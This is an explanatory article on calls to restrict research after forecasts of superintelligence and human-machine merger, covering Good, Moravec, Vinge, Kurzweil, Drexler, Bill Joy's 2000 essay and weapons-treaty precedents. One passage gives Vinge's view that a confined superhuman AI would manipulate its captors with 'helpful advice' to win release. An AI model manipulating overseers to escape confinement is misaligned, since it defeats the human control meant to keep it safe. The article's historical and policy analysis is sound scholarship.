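# Calls to control high-technology research in response to predictions of human-machine merger

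## The predictions and the first doubts that research could be stopped, 1965–1999

Since the 1990s, a number of scientists and inventors have predicted that within decades machines will become superintelligences, intellects that greatly exceed human performance in almost all cognitive tasks. They have also predicted that a human-machine merger will follow, in which people join their minds to these machines through implants or nanoscale devices, or by copying the mind into a machine. Critics have answered that scientists or governments should restrict, supervise or stop the computing and biotechnology research that leads to such machines and to merger. The dispute became widely known in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy read the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and called for giving up whole lines of research. Both the forecasts and the doubts that such research could be stopped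 date from before 2000.

Calls to stop the development of machines are older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, begins with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 feared that machines would become the dominant beings on Earth and urged his readers to destroy every one of them. Butler did not explain how machines would get so far ahead, and an explanation came a century later.

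### What the forecasters predicted

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good guessed that it would consist largely of artificial neural circuitry. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

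Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes for granted that each gain in design ability produces a comparable gain in the next machine. If the next improvement gets harder faster than the designers get smarter, progress levels off. Good was more careful about control. He wrote that humanity need invent nothing further provided the machine is docile enough to tell us how to control it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out that condition.

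Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would reach human equivalence in forty years, or about 2028, according to the publisher's description of *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). He saw this as a continuation of evolution. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an adaptation of the book, describes learning as a faster kind of evolution than genetic evolution because it stores its results in connections between cells instead of in DNA. Moravec expected machines to continue the process at higher speed, and he was fairly cheerful about the human race being "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

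The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name, the singularity, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might appear: computers could "wake up", large networks could do so together with their users, interfaces between people and computers could become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain directly. After that, he argued, progress would be so fast that existing models of the future would stop working, which is what he meant by a singularity. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if it was not going to happen, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it.

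Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) put dates on these predictions. Its central idea, the "law of accelerating returns", is that an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to build the next. Kurzweil traced the falling price of calculation back from integrated circuits through transistors, vacuum tubes and relays to electromechanical machines, and inferred that another technology would take over once chips stopped shrinking.

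Kurzweil restated the law with numbers in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, a 2006 magazine feature introduced by Tucker. He says that the rate of technical change doubles every decade. By his count, the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The next 20 years' worth would take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven, and the twenty-first century would see about 1,000 times the progress of the twentieth. The factor of 1,000 comes from ten doublings, one for each decade (2¹⁰ = 1,024). But it is unclear what a "year of progress" is. Nobody can measure it directly, and any estimate depends a good deal on which inventions one chooses to count. Computing power is easier to measure, because engineers can count operations per second.

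### A doubling calculation

Moravec supplied the best-known target. His method, in the chapter he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), starts from the retina, whose output cells perform about a million detections of edges and motion for each image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The retina handles about ten images per second, so matching it takes

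1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* puts high-end desktop machines at the end of the 1990s at about 1,000 MIPS. Reaching its estimate for the human brain, 100 million MIPS, would take a 100,000-fold increase, or between 16 and 17 doublings. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was higher. He assumed 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Reaching that from the same desktop machine would take about 24 doublings. The predicted dates then depend on how long each doubling takes.

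| Time per doubling | Moravec's brain estimate, starting from 1999 | Kurzweil's brain estimate, starting from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2023 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2035 |
| 24 months | 2032 | 2047 |

Kurzweil began from specialised chips, assumed yearly doubling, and estimated that $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a human brain's in about 2020. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

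The calculation needs several assumptions, some sounder than others. It assumes that doubling continues at a steady pace, that all brain tissue does about as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, and that 100 instructions per detection is a fair measure of what nerve cells do. Experts disagreed widely on the last point. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people believed, so that existing hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Closing the first gap would take 10 doublings and the second 33, or 15 years and about 50 at eighteen months per doubling.

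The weakest assumption in these predictions is that software would keep up with hardware, since a computer as fast as the brain still needs a suitable program to think. Moravec argued that it would, because the performance of AI programs had tended to improve at the same pace as the machines available to researchers. Vinge was less sure, and expected false starts to delay thinking machines until the hardware was well past the human level.

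As of October 2026, the forecasts about computing look reasonably good. Consumer graphics processors perform around 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, and AI systems outdo most people at many written, mathematical and programming tasks, although nobody has demonstrated a superintelligence. The forecasts about the human body have done much worse. In a 2006 article, Kurzweil predicted the full effects of a genetic revolution by 2020 and brain-enhancing nanoscale robots around 2030, but no such robots are close to existing.

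Moravec noted that experimental supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could already do a few million MIPS in 1998. They were only about five doublings short of his target, while desktop computers were nearly 17 short. If he was right, a few rich laboratories would have brain-scale hardware well over a decade before everybody else, and a regulator would have only a small number of machines to watch during that time.

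### Merger, or machines that go on alone

The forecasters described three routes to merger. Implants are the most familiar. Vinge pointed to work on connecting nerves to silicon for artificial limbs, and thought that even a link of 100 bits per second into the brain would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but it would take an enormous number of electrodes placed with great precision, and adding a fast new channel to an adult brain without using the existing ones looked far harder again. (The implants of 2026 are still mostly medical devices for small numbers of patients.)

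Kurzweil preferred nanoscale robots, which he said would work among the brain's cells, communicate wirelessly with one another, and add fast artificial connections to the brain's 100 trillion slow natural ones. This would improve people's memory and pattern recognition and give them direct access to machine intelligence. Uploading would go further and replace the brain altogether by copying its information into a computer, where the mind would then run. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon removing a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, simulating each layer's neurons as it went.

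None of these is needed for Good's explosion, which requires only a machine that designs machines. Moravec's robot successors could likewise arrive without anyone having an implant. The two predictions often appear in the same book, and Kurzweil combined them deliberately because he hoped people would keep up with the machines by becoming partly machine. They would call for different restrictions, however, since a ban on brain implants would not stop a self-improving computer, and a ban on advanced AI would not affect most neural engineering.

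Research on merger also has no clear starting point. Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. His examples of suitable research included office software for teams, chess tournaments for people paired with computers, portable network access and the Internet itself. Some of these were ordinary commercial products by 1993. A regulator who took him seriously would have had to restrict much of computer science, including the devices meant for stroke patients. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be safer than pure AI but came to doubt it, partly because amplified individuals might form a sinister elite and partly because people have evolved to be ready to treat competition as deadly.

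### Why they thought prevention would fail

The argument from rivalry goes back at least to 1966, when Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes, reasoned that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would soon dominate the world, and that this alone guaranteed somebody would build one. Other nations could then either hand over their own decisions to machines or submit to a nation that had done so.

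Vinge made the same argument about law. He wrote that even if every government understood and feared the danger, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He gave no historical examples to support this, and the only bans he mentioned come from fiction.

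Vinge's argument that a ban must fail is also in tension with his belief that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. If nobody could, the country that builds one first gains no lasting advantage, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race. The argument survives because of the steps on the way. A somewhat better machine is useful and still controllable, so each competitor has reason to take the next step, and nobody knows in advance which step is the last safe one. Vinge's claim therefore depends on how well governments can see the danger ahead and whether they trust one another to stop at the same point. It gives a strong reason to expect trouble with a ban but doesn't prove that a ban must fail, and Vinge himself allowed that people could still set the initial conditions and perhaps nudge events in a better direction.

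Good later became more pessimistic. In a biographical note he wrote for an award in 1998, he suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper. He wrote that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it among papers he got from Good's assistant.

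Moravec gave a different kind of reason for going ahead. In 1988 he granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but held that "we have very little choice" because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will strike, and a bigger and more competent culture has a better chance of surviving it. On this view, stopping would be a mistake even if everyone agreed to it. The argument is weaker than it seems, because most of the disasters he listed are rare on the scale of centuries, so a delay of a few decades would sacrifice little protection against them.

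The fullest early discussion of suppressing a technology was about nanotechnology, in the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of themselves. He warned that self-replicating machines could escape control and that governments could gain enormous power over their citizens. But he argued that if individual researchers or a single country held back, others would do the work. A worldwide agreement would need inspectors able to detect small projects in ordinary-looking laboratories, and imposing a halt by force would require something close to world conquest. Drexler concluded that the more cautious and cooperative countries should stay ahead and use their lead to prepare defences.

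Drexler's main defence was the "active shield", an automated system of nanomachines that would patrol for dangerous replicators and destroy them, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Because attackers would design around any fixed defence, the shield would have to cope with whatever hostile engineers could invent, and its builders would first need to play both sides of an arms race in the laboratory. Designing the shield therefore means studying the weapons, which makes it dual-use research (research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes). The shield must also be working before anybody releases a replicator, so the plan depends on its builders having a lead and enough time to use it.

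Drexler proposed confining superhuman AI systems or building rules into them, so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge rejected both safeguards. He compared a confined machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and expected that the prisoner would in time come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly weaker, so competition would favour the dangerous versions and defeat safety standards as well as bans.

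By the end of the decade, enthusiasts were arguing among themselves about regulation. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform humanity, one participant wanted AI research monitored and "curbed if necessary". A reply, *Principle of Nonsuppression*, warned that an AI project might be forced to run in secret, where no outsider could supervise it or correct its errors. The writer also worried that groups would sabotage one another's favourite technologies, and admitted that if others got AI regulated, he might have to push for regulating nanotechnology.

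### The range of controls and three questions

"Stopping research" covers measures of very different strength. They run roughly from mild to severe as follows.

| Control | How it works | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Professional codes and standards | Researchers agree on safe designs and procedures | People who care about their standing in the field |
| Funding rules | A funder refuses money or attaches conditions to it | People who need that funder's money |
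| Licensing | An authority inspects a project or product before allowing it | People who work openly under that authority |
| Moratorium | Work of some kind halts for a set time or until stated conditions hold | Volunteers, or everyone under a law or treaty |
| Prohibition | The law bans a kind of work, perhaps with conditions for lifting the ban | Everyone in the countries that adopt it |

Most early proposals were mild. In 1970, Good suggested that somebody start an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In nanotechnology, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* traces the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators to Drexler's book, which was followed by a proposal to write safe designs and tests into standards by consensus. Members of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation,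 continued to discuss regulation through the 1990s.

The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a book chapter, describes a licensing scheme that divides nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose manufacturing systems could make it cheaply for everyone. People who could legally get what they wanted would have less reason to break the rules. The scheme would not satisfy someone who wanted a weapon, or a country that wanted a lead over other countries.

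Every control in the table raises three questions: whether it is desirable, given the cures and other benefits it would delay; whether the parties whose cooperation it needs would agree to it; and whether anybody could enforce it, which includes finding out who is cheating. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another. Moravec's argument about viruses and asteroids concerns only desirability. Cade and Vinge discussed agreement, and Drexler's worry about hidden laboratories concerns enforcement.

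Enforcement can make agreement easier, because a government that can check on its rivals risks less by signing. Mark Gubrud's conference paper on nanotechnology and security, archived by the Foresight Institute, is one of the few early works to consider this. He thought it possible to design international arrangements that combine arms control with verification, meaning methods that give one party good reason to believe another is keeping an agreement. But he expected such arrangements to need unprecedented cooperation and restraint, and to collapse easily if nations kept threatening one another with force. A ban without good verification might even do harm, because the most law-abiding researchers would stop and leave the field to the others.

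## Bill Joy's case for giving up dangerous research, 2000

In the autumn of 1998, Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy spoke at a technology conference called Telecosm and afterwards met by chance in the hotel bar. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor, and he took away part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, to read.

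The book alarmed Joy. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up both the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. The technology reporter Markoff (2000) pointed out that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy, however, had spent his career building the computers that Kurzweil's forecasts relied on.

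### Two objections to merger

Joy's first objection to human-machine merger was that the person might not survive it. He asked what the chances were that people who downloaded themselves into their technology would still be themselves, or even human. He thought it far more likely that a robotic existence would be nothing like a human one. He gave almost no argument for this in the essay, but in *An Interview with Bill Joy* he told Walker that silicon life forms would evolve and so would not stay human for long.

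That is a reason to worry about later generations of machines, but it doesn't settle what happens to the first person who uploads. Someone who woke up in a computer with all their memories might still be the same person, whatever their successors turned into. Searle's point would have supported Joy's case better, because a person doesn't survive as a copy that isn't conscious, but Joy didn't use it. He did raise his worries over dinner with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis may well have been right, but people can get used to a loss, so his answer doesn't meet the objection either.

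Joy's other objection was that pursuing near immortality raises the risk of extinction, because it requires the same technologies that could kill everyone. This objection holds even if uploading works perfectly. Everyone would share the risk for the benefit of the people who want to live for centuries. The rest of his essay is about this risk. Joy did not object to longer lives as such, and told Walker that people might extend their lifespans substantially in the bodies they already have.

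### From self-replication to mass destruction

Kurzweil's book quotes a long passage on dependence on machines and names its author, Theodore Kaczynski, only on the next page. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with bombs over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. Kaczynski supposed that people would let machines make more and more decisions because machines made better ones. Eventually nobody would understand the systems well enough to run them, and turning them off "would amount to suicide". Alternatively, a small elite would keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else's work.

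Joy found support for this in Moravec's later writing. Moravec compared people facing superior robots to the South American marsupials that northern mammals displaced after North and South America joined. He reasoned that in a completely free market, competition among robot industries would push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could afford, though governments could tax the robots and support people, perhaps for a long while.

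Joy built most of his case on the danger of something escaping from a laboratory, although nothing does in any of these stories. He singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), where robotics includes artificial intelligence, because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ can make more of itself, so the damage no longer depends on how much its maker produced. If the number of self-copying devices doubled every hour, one device would become about 17 million (2²⁴) in a day. Joy knew about runaway copying from his work on computer networks, where at worst it disables machines or takes down a network, but it could do much more damage in the physical world.

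Joy feared a different disaster from each field. In genetics it was a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a deranged molecular biologist releases a disease that kills selectively. In nanotechnology it was what people in the field call "gray goo", Drexler's scenario in which artificial bacteria spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. In robotics it was an intelligent machine that makes evolved copies of itself. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000, and thought that would be enough to build such a machine.

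Joy then argued that small groups or even individuals could cause such a disaster. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Joy claimed that GNR would require neither, and that people could use these technologies with knowledge alone. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He told Walker that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were all turning into work done on computers, and that as this continued the barrier to entry would fall and finally disappear.

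Joy overstated this. A design for a virus is a computer file, but making the virus, keeping it alive and getting it to spread still take skill and equipment. In AI, nearly the opposite of his prediction has happened so far. The most capable systems of 2026 come from a few companies with enormous data centres, although anyone can copy a finished model once its developer releases it.

He also read too much into the news about nanotechnology. Conversations with physicists after 1989 had convinced him that it might never work. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics was now practical, and he concluded that the breakthrough to Drexler's assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years. But molecular electronics uses individual molecules as circuit elements, which don't copy themselves. No assembler had been built by 2020,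 when the 20 years ended.

### What the risk estimates rest on

Joy cited two estimates of the risk of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. The two estimates are compatible, since Kurzweil's phrase allows for any risk below 50 percent. Joy noted that neither estimate included the many horrible outcomes short of extinction.

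Kurzweil offered no calculation. Leslie's number, from a 1996 book, is a personal judgement he reached after considering many separate dangers. It covers the next five centuries, which Joy did not mention. Joy added in a footnote that Leslie thought the risk substantially higher if one accepts the "doomsday argument" of the physicist Brandon Carter.

Carter's argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born so far, and that humanity will either die out after 200 billion births or colonise the galaxy and reach 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random member of the whole human race, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two in the first case and one in 2,000 in the second. Finding yourself among them therefore multiplies the odds of an early end by 1,000. If you had thought an early end was 10 percent likely,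 you should now think it is about 99 percent likely.

Many philosophers reject this argument because they see no reason to treat oneself as a random draw from a population that includes people who may never exist. Leslie himself wrote that it generates no risk estimate and only revises existing ones. It works the same way for asteroids as for nanotechnology, so it gives no basis for choosing which research to give up. Joy had used it before, in an October 1999 speech to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In that speech, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) called the argument controversial but took it to support the suspicion that we live at a uniquely dangerous time.

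The danger Joy described would still be large even if his numbers were quite wrong. By Joy's account, the physicists of the Manhattan Project went ahead with the first atomic test after a calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. If Leslie overestimated the risk by a factor of 1,000, the corrected figure would still be 100 times that. But Joy had no estimate of how far relinquishment would reduce the risk, and he needed one, because a large danger is a poor reason for a policy that does not reduce it.

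### Why Joy saw no other option

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out two alternatives, leaving Earth and building shields. Some people had proposed colonising the galaxy with von Neumann probes, self-copying machines that travel from star to star. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and whether the colonists would take their troubles with them. He could have added that the probes are self-replicating robots, so this escape would require building more of the technology people were fleeing.

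Joy began his discussion of shields with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that even very expensive local defences would let a few percent of the missiles through. Joy thought Drexler's active shield would be extremely dangerous because it might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He also believed that GNR weapons would arrive before any shield was ready. He told Walker that a defence "has to be perfect" because it must stop every virus, including new ones.

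Joy argued against defensive shields because they would have to be perfect, but he never applied that standard to relinquishment. If he is right that small groups could destroy the world, a ban would have to be perfect too, because stopping 99 out of 100 such groups would still leave one able to do it.

Joy wrote in his essay that ideas "can't be put back in a box" because people can copy them freely. But until someone works out how to build a dangerous replicator, the research takes experts, money and years. At that stage inspectors would need to watch only the advanced laboratories, whereas after publication they would have to watch everybody. This explains why Joy wanted to limit the search for knowledge as well as the building of devices, and why he warned that the last chance to assert control was approaching fast.

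Dangerous work is hard to recognise at that early stage. Joy described progress in GNR as a sequence of small, individually sensible advances that add up to great power, and thought the last step might come as suddenly as the cloning of a mammal. He never listed what scientists should give up. He thought golden rice, which was genetically engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably good if developed carefully. But he also wrote that all genetic engineering works by self-replication, the feature he considered most dangerous, so that feature doesn't distinguish golden rice from a plague. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that such technologies were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and oversight.

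Joy's list of options is also too short. Vaccines, laboratory safety rules, licensing and legal liability are all imperfect, but several imperfect measures together might lower the risk a good deal. He dealt with liability in a footnote, quoting David Forrest, who had written on regulating nanotechnology. Forrest observed that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology. Joy wrote that this left only government regulation, which he did not find comforting.

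### How he proposed to enforce it

Whether Joy's plan could work depended most on verification, which he admitted would be harder the more difficult it was to tell relinquished activities from legitimate ones. He thought nuclear weapons had been the easier case because commercial and military uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate, atomic tests were hard to hide, and inspectors could measure radioactivity. Research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) does not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and because companies do most of it, governments could not easily confine it to national laboratories.

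Inspection would come first, modeled on biological weapons control but on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors would have to visit physical facilities and also work in "cyberspace", because much of the research would consist of data and programs. This would be far more intrusive than counting missiles in silos, because files can be stored anywhere and inspectors would have to read them to identify them. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action.

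Companies would also object to showing inspectors their trade secrets, so he suggested new forms of protection for intellectual property but gave no details. Presumably a company would lose less by opening its laboratories if the law stopped rivals from using what they learned.

Joy wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to have the courage to blow the whistle on violations even at high personal cost. He was following Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and in 1995 asked all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told*, a London group called the Institute for Social Invention had already proposed an oath for scientists, engineers and executives, who would vow to practise their profession "with conscience and dignity".

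The oath suits Bethe's purpose better than Joy's. A physicist designing a warhead knows what it is for, so an oath can appeal to the physicist's conscience. Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture that led to a disaster nobody foresaw. Nobody in that business would be breaking an oath, and a whistleblower would have nothing to report. Joy conceded that such accidents would be harder to police.

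Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a local newspaper article, remarked that Joy offered little practical advice beyond relinquishment. Joy partly agreed, telling Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that the essay would have been less striking if it had proposed solutions. He had since written a book of prescriptions but was holding it back because they didn't satisfy him. By then he also opposed central government schemes and wanted scientific communities to police themselves, though he thought they would accept this only after a catastrophe.

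A year later Joy made two more proposals, according to Heron's summary of a *New York Times Magazine* article. Businesses would have to insure against catastrophe if their peers considered their research risky, and guilds of scientists could keep dangerous information secret, such as the genetic code of plague or flu. (Joy returned to the flu example in a 2005 article with Kurzweil.) The Foresight Institute quoted him as preferring insurance to regulation because it would make the riskiest products too expensive to sell. The insurance proposal is more specific than anything in the essay and would probably help with accidents of ordinary size. It wouldn't work for extinction because of Forrest's problem from the footnote, since no insurer could pay for the loss of the biosphere and no one would survive to make a claim.

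### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's best evidence that relinquishment could work was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he called a "shining example". In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive programme, without asking any other country to do the same, destroy its stockpile, and keep only defensive research. By Joy's account, the weapons took enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so continuing the research would have helped America's enemies acquire them.

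This reasoning is sound, and unlike most arguments for arms control, it doesn't depend on trust. If the country that leads a field stops working on it, others have less to steal, whether or not its rivals also stop. But the United States gave up little. It kept its nuclear arsenal, its military doubted that germs were much use in war, and no company lost a market.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972, bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Whether a culture of anthrax is legal therefore depends largely on its owner's intended use. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* called the treaty "a thin reed" for Joy's argument, because it allows defensive research nearly identical to offensive research, and Iraq and the Soviet Union, among others,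 had ignored its obligations or helped the weapons spread.

Joy had asked for a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, but no such regime existed in 2000. Diplomats in Geneva were still trying to negotiate one. Atiyah, Benjamin and colleagues (2000) noted in *Misuse of Science*, a background paper for the Pugwash meetings of scientists on arms control, that the Biological Weapons Convention had no organisation, budget, inspections or sanctions.

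The Soviet programme shows how much this mattered. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and within about two years was expanding its weapons work. Much of it took place inside Biopreparat, which had tens of thousands of staff and posed as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments understood the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

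A government that wanted to cheat had therefore done so for well over a decade, using an apparently ordinary pharmaceutical business as cover. This is a serious problem for a plan to police real pharmaceutical businesses. But an insider, Pasechnik, exposed the programme, so Joy had some reason to rely on whistleblowers. Pasechnik had to leave his country to do it, however, and by then the programme had been running for about 15 years.

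The attempt to add inspections failed soon after Joy's essay. In August 2000, when Atiyah and colleagues were writing, the negotiators broadly agreed that countries should declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities, and that an international body should investigate suspected violations. They disagreed about random visits to the declared sites. Supporters thought these visits would deter people from using legitimate plants as cover for forbidden work. Pharmaceutical trade associations, particularly American ones, backed the opponents. In July 2001 the United States, whose earlier decision Joy admired, rejected the entire draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The talks collapsed. Joy had predicted the American resistance almost exactly.

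Inspection has worked better under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cited. Its inspectorate carried out nearly 700 inspections in its first three years, covering 60 weapons production facilities in nine countries and storage sites holding some eight million munitions and containers. The convention's "managed access" rules let a company cover equipment or papers unrelated to the inspection, which is perhaps the nearest thing to the trade-secret protection Joy had in mind. But chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones, since an army needs tonnes of them, while a few germs can grow into a new stock.

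Atiyah and colleagues valued the biological treaty mainly because it states a clear norm. They pointed out that the only use of biological weapons in war appears to have been by the Japanese army in Manchuria, decades before the treaty. This restraint in using the weapons supports Joy's case, but he was asking for restraint in research, which is much rarer. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were developing biological weapons for much of the time the weapons went unused.

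### The Baruch Plan and commercial research

Joy's other precedent was a failure. In 1946 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which proposed that nations hand over their dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. The report rejected relying on inspection alone. The agency would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and leave the safer uses to nations. If inspectors found a country running its own enrichment plant, they would not have to determine whether its purpose was legitimate, because merely having the plant would be a violation.

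Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the plan was never adopted. Joy followed the historian Richard Rhodes, who blamed the plan's failure on Baruch's punishments but thought Stalin would almost certainly have refused it without them. Joy concluded that the world had missed an opportunity and should move faster next time. But if Rhodes was right about Stalin, there was hardly an opportunity to miss, and moving faster would not have helped.

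The cases differ from commercial GNR research in ways that mostly hurt Joy's plan.

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons in 1946 | Commercial GNR research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Governments, sometimes behind civilian fronts | Governments | Mainly companies, with universities |
| What an inspector looks for | Signs of purpose, since materials and methods overlap | Uranium, large plants, radioactivity | Signs of purpose, in laboratories and in computer files |
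| What stopping costs | A weapon of doubtful military value | A decisive weapon | Medicines, other products and profits |

The 1946 ownership scheme applies only where there is something scarce to own. Joy insisted that GNR had no equivalent of uranium, and if he was right, the scheme is useless for it. Nixon's reasoning applies better, because a company well ahead of its competitors could decline to develop something dangerous and so leave imitators without a model. If several companies are at nearly the same stage, one company's restraint achieves much less, since another will soon do the same work.

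The comparison with Nixon's decision is weakest on the cost of stopping. Nixon could close a programme that the government owned and the armed forces barely wanted. A company that gives up a promising line of research loses the income from it, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the added safety. Joy told Reiss that markets kept putting money into these fields because they "don't have to pay the bill" if something goes wrong. He had already told Markoff, in a telephone interview the week before his essay appeared, that he doubted anyone could rein in such advances in the commercial world.

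## The replies to Joy, 2000–2005

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, was one of his more sympathetic critics. When other commentators called self-replicating machines a fantasy, Kurzweil usually defended Joy. He expected that ordinary biotechnology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and he thought researchers should give up some kinds of work. But he objected to giving up whole fields, as did most of Joy's other critics. Their reasons often conflict with Kurzweil's, and a few support Joy's argument.

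### Kurzweil's objections to broad bans

Kurzweil argued that nobody could separate a field such as nanotechnology from the rest of science. Many separate projects with different aims were shrinking components in every branch of engineering, so there was no central programme to close. He supported this argument with another passage from Kaczynski, who had written that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and that society can't keep the good parts of technology and throw away the bad. Kurzweil agreed, but did not accept Kaczynski's view that the bad outweighed the good.

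Taken literally, the passage rules out Kurzweil's own proposal, because if the bad parts can't be separated from the good, nobody can give up one dangerous design and keep the rest of the field. Kurzweil needs a weaker claim, that fields depend on one another but particular designs can often be dropped. That seems right, since nuclear physics gave us medical isotopes as well as bombs, and governments restrict uranium enrichment without closing physics departments. But if some parts are separable, each case has to be examined on its own, and some of the separable parts may be large.

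He also said that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". This is true of anyone who stops alone. If all competitors stopped together, none would lose ground to the others, although everyone would still go without the products. The objection therefore depends mostly on whether rivals could agree to stop, and military rivalry makes agreement harder.

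His argument about the sick is stronger. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that work on bioengineered treatments had to stop because somebody might misuse the same techniques. Joy had not asked for that, but he had never said exactly which research he would allow, so he could not easily promise that work on cures would continue.

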